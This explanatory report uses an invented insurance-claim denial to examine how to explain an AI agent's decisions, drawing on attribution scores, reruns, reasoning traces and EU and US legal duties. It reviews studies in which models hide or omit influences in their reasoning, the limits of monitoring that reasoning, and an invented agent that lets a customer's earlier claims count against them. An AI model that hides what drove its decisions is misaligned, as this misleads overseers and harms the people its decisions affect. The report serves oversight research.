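$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 d_1 + \beta_2 d_2 + \dots)}}$$

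Here $d_1$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, on a standardised scale, and $\beta_1$ is that feature's weight. The weight was 0.285 for citations that supported their claims and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If two answers were otherwise equal, one extra unit of supporting citations would raise the chance of winning from 50% to 57.1%, and one extra unit of irrelevant citations would raise it to 56.8%. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational, so something else about answers with many citations may have attracted the votes.

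Explanations can also help readers. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite research in which both lay people and experts found written narratives much easier to understand than raw SHAP scores. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for explaining clinical predictions, reports that narratives scored 0.793 on how well they made sense, compared with 0.270 for raw SHAP. An earlier paper by Hong and Roth, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), tested people as well as AI judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

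Eidt and Feldhus tested 18 computer science students on what their tool's charts and AI-written explanations meant. Novices answered 95% of the questions correctly, and experts answered all of them correctly. The researchers conclude that the explanations narrowed the gap between the groups, but they did not compare students with and without the explanations, and the questions may have been easy.

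Easier reading and higher trust do not necessarily lead to better decisions. Ding and colleagues found mixed results in earlier studies of whether explanations raise trust, partly because some studies asked people how they felt and others observed what they did. Neither their own experiment nor Search Arena measured whether readers caught wrong answers.

The insurer could test whether its own claims managers notice wrong explanations. It can use reruns to find denials where the letter names the main cause and denials where it names something else, then mix them and ask the managers which letters to send back. If the managers returned 30% of the wrong explanations and 28% of the right ones, they could barely tell the two apart. A second group could receive the same letters with the rerun results attached. If this group returned 70% of the wrong explanations and 10% of the right ones, the added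 evidence would have improved their judgement. If it returned fewer letters of both kinds than the first group, the evidence would only have made the managers more confident.

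## How much would the reasoning trace have added?

Suppose the insurer runs an open-weight model and kept the agent's reasoning trace for the denied water-damage claim. Next to the log, an invented trace might look like this:

| Point in the log | Reasoning trace | What the log lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the claim lookup | "Aim to settle this in one session." | The agent's stated goal |
| After the plumber's report | "Slow leak. It may have been out of sight, so photographs would help." | An option the agent considered |
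| Before the policy search | "But two claims last year. Look for an exclusion first." | The point where the plan changed |

The agent never asked for photographs, so the log has no entry for that option. The log contains the policy search but does not mark it as a change of plan. With this trace, an investigator would know which fact to remove in a rerun instead of having to test everything in the context.

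But the trace might also have read "Slow leak, clause 4.2 applies, deny", even if the note about earlier claims had caused the denial. That trace would have added almost nothing to the denial letter.

### Judging with and without the reasoning

OpenAI measures the value of traces with a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in December 2025. A model carries out a task, and a second model, the judge, answers a question about what the first one did. The judge sees the reasoning, the actions and final answer, or all of these. Some questions ask whether a planted hint changed the answer. Others ask which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score multiplies two rates:

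$$\text{g-mean}^2 = P(\text{judge says yes} \mid \text{yes is right}) \times P(\text{judge says no} \mid \text{no is right})$$

A judge with rates of 80% and 90% scores 0.72, while one that always answers yes scores 0. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) puts the overall scores in the original study at roughly 0.7 to 0.8.

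OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the tests on a newer model. Judges that could read the reasoning did substantially better than judges limited to actions and answers, and longer reasoning generally helped them more. But the advantage was smaller than with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because the judges learned less from Astra's reasoning and more from its actions and answers. The reasoning was less useful mostly because shorter traces omitted or weakened the evidence, and some traces were empty.

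Longer traces did not always help. In a test with health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so an investigator who has the trace should still read the final answer.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares what open-weight models wrote in their reasoning and in their answers after a hint had influenced them. In 55.4% of cases the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8% neither mentioned it.

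How much the reasoning adds also depends on the question. According to OpenAI, a judge can detect many highly destructive actions without the reasoning because the actions are incriminating enough. The reasoning matters more when an honest mistake and a deliberate choice lead to the same actions. The denied claim is similar, because the agent's actions fit a denial based on either the clause or the note.

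### How often traces leave out an influence

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

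Duzan and Cooper Stickland ran a test closer to the insurer's case. They gave seven reasoning models a task along with an irrelevant detail, such as a passing remark about an airline's labour practices in a question about which flight to book. They kept the cases where the detail had changed the model's behaviour. A judge then read the reasoning and decided whether the detail had played a part. In a second version, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had. The table shows the percentage of cases where the judge found the influence.

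| Task | Detail mentioned in passing | Model told to use the detail and hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choice between two options | 16 | 62 |
| Rating essays, job applicants, patients or creative writing | 57 | 68 |
| Hard exam questions, with a pattern in the position of the example answers | 5 (six models), 75 (Grok 3 Mini) | 60 |
| Choosing a code library | 93 | 94 |

Models that were told to hide the influence often disclosed it, because the instruction appeared in their reasoning. A stored note contains no such instruction, so the middle column is the better guide to the denied claim. The results in that column range from 0.16 for everyday choices to 0.81 for code libraries on OpenAI's scale, so an average over many tasks can be a poor guide to any one of them.

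In the rating tasks, the judge found the influence in 46% of cases for job applicants and 42% for patients. When the researchers told the models to focus on the substance and ignore other context, these figures fell to 9% and 5%. A similar instruction in the everyday choices reduced detection from 16% to 5% but barely reduced how often the detail changed the choice. An insurer that tells its agent to ignore earlier claims could therefore remove the note from the trace while the note still affects the decision. In some of the missed cases, the trace discussed the detail and then dismissed it, so a trace containing "The earlier claims are irrelevant" would not establish that the claims had no effect.

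The insurer can work out roughly how much a trace that never mentions the note is worth as evidence. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that the note mattered. If it did, the trace would mention its influence 46% of the time, and if it did not, the trace would never mention it. A trace without any mention then leaves

$$P(\text{note mattered} \mid \text{no mention}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.54}{0.5 \times 0.54 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 0.35$$

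If the rate is 9% instead of 46%, the result is 0.48, so the lack of a mention provides almost no evidence. A trace that cites the note as a reason for the denial would be far more informative.

These rates come from models that are no longer the newest, including Claude Opus 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. The judge was also told which detail to look for, so an investigator who had never thought of the note would probably miss more than the judge did.

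*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what the three leading developers had published by mid-October 2026. None publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI measure faithfulness differently, so figures for newer models are hard to compare. Anthropic's audits still find unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggest that Astra's reasoning is less faithful than its predecessor's in some situations. Google DeepMind's safety reports do not systematically include faithfulness tests.

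A trace can also be incomplete because some models do useful computation that leaves no readable text, as Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) found in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*.

### Summaries in place of the full trace

An insurer that rents its model will usually get a summary of the reasoning at best. Direct comparisons of summaries with full traces are scarce, but *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that summaries were much shorter than the reasoning and could leave out its substance. In the invented trace, only one short line shows the note's influence, and a summary could easily omit it.

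In Duzan and Cooper Stickland's study, the judge could read only summaries of Claude's reasoning, so the results for Claude already include any such loss. The researchers could not tell whether an unmentioned detail was missing from the reasoning itself or only from the summary.

A summary may be easier to read than the original reasoning. In tests reported in OpenAI's system card, the UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra reasons in a compressed style, with some phrases whose meaning is unclear. But the institute also found that summaries were sometimes missing, with up to 80% absent on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

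### Checking a trace against the records

Where a trace does exist, the log can expose some of its errors. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, check the reasoning of search agents at three points:

- Before a search, does the reasoning give a motive for the query?
- After a search, does the reasoning make proper use of the text that came back?
- At the end, does the last piece of reasoning support the answer?

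A language model judges the first two. For the third, software searches the reasoning for the answer's wording, and another model tests whether the reasoning implies the answer.

On questions that require several facts, the reasoning of Search-R1, one of the agents from the citation tests, made proper use of the retrieved text only 56.4% of the time. The best agent reached 58.6%. Correct answers were no guarantee of sound reasoning, as two versions of Search-R1 illustrate on simpler questions:

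| Measure | Standard version | "Format" version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 48.0% | 48.8% |
| Reasoning uses the retrieved text properly | 68.5% | 24.1% |
| Answer appears in the last piece of reasoning | 80.8% | 3.2% |

Someone who compared only the answers would think the two agents were equally good. But the second agent's reasoning would be nearly useless as an explanation, because its answers almost never appear in the reasoning just before them.

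Zhou and colleagues then trained an agent with rewards for passing the checks, a method they call VERITAS. Compared with Search-R1, the agent's use of retrieved text improved by about 14%, the support for its answers improved by about 7.7%, and its accuracy also rose.

The insurer could use the same checks to catch a trace that describes a burst pipe when the plumber reported a slow leak. But a trace that mentions only the leak and the clause would probably pass, because it fits the log. Training a model to pass the checks has the same weakness, since it rewards traces that fit the log whether or not the reasoning in them led to the answer.

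### Should a trace count as an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy explanation. They require its steps to be sound, the conclusion to depend on those steps, and the trace to include all the relevant causes. In one of their examples, a model gets a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". It writes a derivation that includes invented arithmetic and ends in 4. An analysis of the model's internals found that the written steps had little effect on the answer, which came from the hint.

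They also describe cases where a model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16 and later uses the correct length, 13, without noting the correction. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so the model must have done something that the text omits. This is stronger evidence than a missing mention of a hint, because the text contradicts the result.

Defenders of traces reply that many tests use questions too easy to need written reasoning. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* argues that on hard enough tasks, a model has to use readable reasoning as working memory. Duzan and Cooper Stickland found some support for this when they replaced a detail about an airline with a chain of facts that the model had to connect, such as which company runs the airline and who handles its baggage. The judge then found the influence in 51% of cases, up from 12%,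 but still missed it in the rest.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to hint tests because a trace, like any explanation, has to leave things out, so one that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed a hint test were faithful by other measures. The paper's 2025 version also reports that models mentioned hints much more often when they had more room to reason, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

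This is a fair defence of traces in general, but it does not help the customer much. A trace that mentions the leak and the clause but omits the note may contain nothing false and still leave out the one fact that would change the customer's view of the decision. The test in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. It measures whether people can follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning contains everything they would need to reach the same output. Leading models of the time scored well on it, but a trace that omits the note could also score well, because the leak and the clause are enough to reach a denial.

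The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues would keep traces as a means of communication but would not rely on them without further checks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), which presents the AI industry's view, calls trace monitoring a useful layer of defence but "not a silver bullet". It says monitoring is most effective against harms that require complex reasoning.

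The remaining disagreement is about which decisions require written reasoning, and models can do a growing range of tasks without it. The AI Security Institute estimated that Astra, without writing any reasoning, can solve about half of the competition maths problems that take people 31 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent problem length was under four minutes. The institute warns that the new estimate may be too high if some of the problems were in Astra's training data. Even so, turning down a claim because of a slow leak and two earlier claims takes far less reasoning than one of the 31-minute problems. The agent could have counted the note against the customer without writing anything about it, so the insurer would need the reruns even if it had saved the whole trace.

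## What should an explanation built from records say?

The insurer now has to write to the customer about the denied water-damage claim, using the claim's log, a set of attribution scores and two denial rates. "The note was in your file" and "The note decided your claim" need very different evidence, but a fluent writer can switch from one to the other without noticing. One safeguard is to grade every sentence by the evidence that supports it.

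### Five grades of claim

| Grade | Example | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | "The agent set your claim to 'denied' at 10:02:31." | A log entry | Signs of tampering, or another system's record that contradicts the entry |
| Available to the model | "The agent had received the note when it denied the claim." | The full input of the model call that produced the denial | A reliable copy of that input without the note |
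| Scored high in attribution | "Removing the note lowered the chance of a denial more than removing anything else." | The scores, the method, the output it scored and what replaced the removed text | A different ranking when the insurer repeats the measurement or removes duplicate passages together |
| Changed the decision in reruns | "Without the note, the agent denied the claim far less often." | Repeated runs with and without the note, on the same model version | A difference that chance could easily explain, or an edit that also changed something else |
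| Unknown | "We do not know why the agent counted the note against you." | A list of what the insurer checked and what was missing | Evidence that answers the question |

A recorded claim is about the record, which may be wrong about the world. The log proves that a tool returned "Slow leak", but the plumber may have misjudged the leak. Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, divides claims about agents' records much more finely, into 14 kinds. Separate claims cover whether a record is intact, when it existed and where it came from, and each has its own assumptions. Brömme treats the validity of a record's meaning as a recurring limitation.

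A fact can meet a later grade without meeting the earlier ones. If the note has a near-zero score but changes the decision in reruns, the insurer should report the reruns, because they also measure the note's indirect effect.

The wording also has to match the evidence within a grade. Reruns measure how the agent tends to treat the claim, so a sentence about what caused the decision in this customer's case needs a "probably".

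The word "unknown" can also hide a lack of effort. If the insurer could rerun the claim but hasn't, it should write "We have not tested this", because a customer who reads "We do not know" will assume that somebody tried to find out.

### The Minimal Explanation Packet

A graded sentence is useful only if somebody can find the evidence for it. Chaduvula and colleagues propose keeping the two together in a *Minimal Explanation Packet*, which has three parts:

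1. The explanation, in a form people can read.
2. The evidence and context behind it, such as the request, the tool calls and their results, and the retrieved documents.
3. Verification signals, which indicate how far to trust the explanation.

For a program that sorts job advertisements, the explanation might be a set of SHAP scores, and the evidence would be the advertisement, the predicted category and the program's confidence. The verification signal would be how stable the ranking of the top words is when someone changes the text slightly. For an agent that books flights, the explanation is an account linking its reasoning to its actions. The verification signals are a checklist of requirements, such as correct tool use, and a test of whether the agent behaves consistently when replaying the task.

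The packet would make the insurer's letter easier to audit, but a wrong letter could still come with a complete packet. If the explanation named only the clause, the log would support every fact in it, and a checklist would show that the agent had used the right tools. The agent would also do well on the replay test, since it denied the claim in 45 of 50 unchanged runs, but an agent that reliably holds earlier claims against customers will behave consistently too. The third part therefore has to include a test of the suspected cause, which here means the reruns without the note. Chaduvula and colleagues note that their software offers little support for such tests and leave them to future work. They used the packet to organise their own analysis and did not test whether it helped anyone judge an explanation.

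Software can enforce the link between sentences and evidence. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026), a program tracks each requirement of the task through an agent's run. It compares the agent's commitments with the available evidence and uses fixed rules to label the result a match or a mismatch. It counts a requirement as satisfied only if it can identify an explicit reference in the trace. A language model then writes the final account from the resulting structured report, under constraints.

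The insurer could give its own narrator a table of graded claims, each with its log entry or test result, and reject any sentence that has no row in the table. This would catch "We inspected your photographs" when the agent never asked for any. Because the check would miss omissions, the rules should also require the narrator to mention whichever fact had the largest measured effect.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) proposes a similar "minimum action-evidence bundle" for actions with consequences outside the system, such as setting a claim's status. It is meant to link the rules for an action to the controls on the running agent and the later audit. If a company can't produce the bundle for a risky action, outsiders have little reason to believe its claims about controlling the agent. Checking that a company can produce it is a sensible test before an agent goes into service, but an insurer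 could show that a denial followed its procedures without knowing what caused the denial.

### When attribution methods disagree

Attribution scores can be awkward to report because two methods may rank the same evidence differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on eight predictive models and four datasets, and found that the methods often disagreed. Of the practitioners they interviewed, 84% had met the problem in their daily work, and none seemed to have a principled way to resolve it.

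*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) reports that methods can also give the words of a single input to a language model very different scores. It cites a study of software defects in which methods disagreed most about which factors ranked highest, less about the full ranking and least about whether a factor counted for or against the outcome. If the same holds for a claims agent, which nobody has shown, the insurer can be more confident that the note counted against the customer than that it ranked first.

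Many disagreements between attribution methods disappear on inspection. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods are meant to measure the same quantity. Its protocol first checks that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same pieces. It then compares how each method defines the model's output when part of the input is missing.

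For example, an analyst who scores the whole denial letter may rank the clause first, while one who scores the tool call that set the claim's status ranks the note first. Both should score the tool call, because the customer is asking about the decision. Even then, leave-one-out and ContextCite may disagree because they delete different amounts of text.

It is more worrying if one method gives a different order each time it runs with the same settings. The insurer should then use more samples, and leave the ranking out of the letter if the order still changes. If comparable, stable methods disagree, reruns are the best way to decide what to tell the customer. The insurer should choose its method before seeing any scores, or it will be tempted to keep the one that puts the clause first.

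### When to decline to give a cause

Sometimes the insurer should not name a cause at all:

- The recorded input of the deciding call is incomplete, so a text that nobody logged may have mattered.
- The agent seldom denies the claim when the insurer reruns it unchanged.
- The original model is no longer available, and the only scores come from a different model.
- The reruns are too few to distinguish a large effect from none.

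As an example of the last case, suppose the agent denies the claim in 6 of 10 runs with the note and 4 of 10 without it. The difference is 0.20, with a standard error of about 0.22, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.23 to 0.63. The note might have had a large effect or none. The insurer can't write that the note mattered, and it also can't write that the note made no difference, because that would require a narrow interval around zero.

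If an insurer's agent still denies a claim when either of two facts is removed, but pays it when both are removed, the insurer can write that either fact alone was sufficient for a denial, rather than that the cause is unknown.

Even without a cause, the insurer can tell the customer what the agent received and have a person decide the claim again.

### Two letters about the same claim

A fluent letter might read:

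> We have carefully considered every aspect of your claim. The plumber found a slow leak at a pipe joint. Clause 4.2 of your policy excludes gradual leaks. We have therefore denied your claim.

A graded letter, using the same invented scores and reruns as before, might read:

| Sentence | Grade |
|---|---|
| "When our AI agent denied your claim, it had received your message, the plumber's report, clause 4.2 of your policy and a note that you made two claims last year." | Available to the model |
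| "The report describes a slow leak, and clause 4.2 excludes gradual leaks." | Recorded |
| "When we left out one item at a time, the note had the largest effect on the chance of a denial, and the clause had the second largest." | Scored high in attribution |
| "We ran your claim 50 times with the note and 50 times without it, and the agent denied it 45 times with the note and 15 times without." | Changed the decision in reruns |
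| "The note probably made the difference in your case, but we cannot be certain." | Changed the decision in reruns |
| "We do not know why the agent counted the note against you, because we cannot read its reasoning." | Unknown |

No evidence of any grade supports the fluent letter's first sentence. The search returned clause 6.1, on leaks hidden inside walls, but the software never passed it to the agent. The graded letter starts with a list of what the agent had received. The customer learns from this list that the note exists and can notice that clause 6.1 is missing.

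In the second sentence of the fluent letter, the plumber "found" a slow leak, while in the graded letter the report "describes" one. A customer who thinks the pipe burst can see from the graded letter that the agent relied on someone's description, which another plumber could contradict.

Both letters state correctly that clause 4.2 excludes gradual leaks, so checking the citation would not tell them apart.

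The fluent letter's only causal claim is the word "therefore". That claim has some basis, because the clause did make a denial more likely, but the letter omits the note, which had a larger effect. In the graded letter, the insurer replaces "therefore" with the scores, the rerun results and what they imply for this customer. The insurer also admits that it doesn't know why the note had this effect.

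The two letters would lead to different appeals, though neither settles whether the policy covers the leak. A customer with the fluent letter can argue only about the leak or the policy. With the graded letter, the customer can also point out that the earlier claims were for storm damage or were made by a previous owner of the house.

The graded letter is longer and less reassuring, and the insurer's lawyers may dislike it because it is close to an admission. The insurer could put the rerun result first and move the attribution scores to an appendix, since most customers will care more about what would have happened without the note.

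### What EU law requires

A customer in the EU may be entitled to something closer to the graded letter. In the case behind the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The Austrian court saw clear signs that this account was wrong, because the score the company had disclosed suggested very good credit.

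The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that she could ask for an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data. The right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers decisions made without human involvement that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The right may not apply if the insurer's claims managers genuinely review each denial.

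The Court rejected both a complex formula and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The insurer therefore probably couldn't comply by sending a table of attribution scores or the complete log. The Court suggests that, for a credit profile, telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result could be enough. Reruns without the note provide this kind of information, and the note is personal data about the customer. The fluent letter looks inadequate, because the explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the system used.

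The ruling concerned a credit score and does not address a model that can decide the same case differently each time. With such a model, the insurer would argue that its denial rates describe the procedure, while the customer could reply that only one run decided the claim. It is also unclear whether a system has "used" data that was in the context but had no effect. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a non-binding press release from the Court of Justice, adds that people must be able to understand how the system used their data.

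Under the ruling, complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. If an explanation would reveal trade secrets, the company has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling does not cover the situation where an insurer rents its model and can't hand over the reasoning because it can't read it.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. Handling a home-insurance claim is not on the list, so the Act's rules on logs and explanations are more relevant to a bank that refuses a loan.

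Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the Act sets minimum contents for the logs of some biometric systems, including the times of use and the input data that produced a match. For other systems, it requires recording events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system, but does not list the fields to record. A log of times, tool names and errors might comply without containing the text of a note, and the bank could then not prove what its model had received. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI share the work, because failures often come from unclear roles or poor oversight.

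Companies that use high-risk AI systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months and tell people when such a system is involved in decisions about them, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial law already requires. The logs support claims about what a system recorded, but these duties do not require anyone to preserve the model, so a bank could have the logs and still be unable to rerun the decision.

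Neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output. The July 2026 regulation did not postpone this article, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. Most systems already in use by that date will stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly.

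A bank could describe the system's role by stating what was recorded and what was available to the model. Naming a lending rule might be enough if the "main elements" are the stated grounds, but the bank needs to rerun the system if they are the facts that made a difference to the decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC favours a broad reading, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for explanations to include the specific data used and how the system reached the outcome. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so the GDPR may take precedence for fully automated decisions.

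### What US lenders must tell applicants

US lenders have a much older duty under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. A lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Failing to reach a qualifying score is not a specific enough reason. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.

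If a bank's agent refused a loan mainly because of a stored note, a letter that cited only the applicant's income would be hard to defend. It is less clear how much evidence the bank needs for the reasons it gives. A log can show that the note was available to the agent, which might be enough to say the agent "considered" it. But a log can't show which reasons were the principal ones. To determine that, the bank needs attribution scores or, preferably, reruns of the decision.
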